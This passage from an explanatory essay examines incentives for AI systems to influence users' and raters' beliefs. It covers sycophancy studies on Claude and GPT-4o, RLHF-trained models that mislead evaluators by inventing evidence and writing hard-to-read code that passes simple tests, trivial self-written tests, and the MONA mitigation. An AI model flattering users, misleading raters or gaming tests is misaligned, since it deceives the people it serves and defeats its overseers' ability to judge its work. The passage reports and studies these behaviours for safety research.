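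Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but users tended to rate conversations with such potential more highly. This correlation suggests that training on ratings would not reliably discourage distortion, though it does not prove that distortion caused the higher ratings. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which flattering answers worsened people's judgement, yet people still preferred the models that gave them.

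In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that proved too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have contributed to the sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

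That change could help with flattery that users later regret, but it could also increase the reward for changing what satisfies them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. The first time a system shows him one, he rates it −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one +100. Doing nothing scores 0. A system that plans one step ahead leaves Bob alone, while one that plans three steps ahead converts him.

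### Changing what raters believe

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training affected real people's beliefs. One model answered questions about long passages, and another wrote computer programs. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and had people judge whether the models' outputs from before and after reinforcement learning were correct. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes for each, and the 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

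| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong judgements before | Wrong judgements after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. In the first row, people judged the trained model's answers less accurately than chance. The question-answering model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote incorrect code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests people tended to try.

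The reward in this training came from a fixed reward model or from two automatic tests, so the evaluators' beliefs do not lie between the answer and the reward in the influence diagram. By Everitt and colleagues' criterion, the models therefore had no incentive to influence the evaluators. The models misled them anyway, probably because the automatic rewards shared the evaluators' weaknesses. A reward model trained on the judgements of people who are persuaded by rhetoric will tend to reward rhetoric. Replacing a rater's live approval with a fixed prediction of it removes the path through the rater's beliefs, but does not remove any errors that the prediction has copied.

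Shortening the system's horizon removes some other paths. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) reward each action only for its immediate result and an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. They prove that the system then has no control incentive on later states or rewards. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were trivial to pass, while MONA produced programs that did better on independent tests.

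A system trained with MONA still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA cannot prevent a chatbot from telling people what they want to hear in a single answer. The method may also prevent a system from learning good strategies whose value the overseer does not foresee.

### Teaching also works through beliefs

Some useful systems work by changing what people think, and an objective that never rewarded such changes would give them no incentive to do their job. Suppose a tutoring system's reward is a pupil's exam mark. Its explanations raise the mark by improving the pupil's understanding, so if the objective holds understanding at its baseline, even the best explanation gets no more reward than saying nothing. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about educational assistants and therapy chatbots, which people may use because they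 want to change.

They also argue that the structure of a problem may not reveal whether influence is good. With the same numbers, Bob's story could be about exercise, which he hates at first and later values. The diagram and the incentive would be identical, but many people would approve of the system's influence. One of the eight objectives they compare allows influence only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. This objective protects Bob from conspiracy theories, but it also rules out the exercise, because both are worse than doing nothing under his original preferences. They conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks harmful influence or is too cautious.

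Other criteria concern how the influence works. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, suggests that a robot may influence people if it does so openly, helps them pursue their own goals and lets them knowingly refuse. Detecting influence is therefore not enough to show manipulation. *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a post about the study of Claude conversations, similarly distinguishes steering that distorts from steering that informs, and describes most of the influence it covers as helpful.

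In the booking example, "your booking failed" and "your booking succeeded" both affect the rating through the user's belief, but one of them is false. A developer can check whether the booking exists and reward the chatbot accordingly, without removing belief from the objective. Likewise, an exam can test whether a pupil understands fractions. Political preferences have no such check, which makes the case for a path-specific objective much stronger there. The definition of a delicate variable already allows for this difference, because it covers only variables for which designers cannot easily specify a good reward.

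Therapy and health advice are harder to classify because the user's goals may themselves change. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order some. If she has reconsidered on her own, respecting her new preference seems reasonable. If the assistant has spent months soothing her worries about her health because that kept her satisfied, it has partly caused her new request. Her preferences are the same in both cases, so the assistant would need to know what changed them to tell the cases apart.
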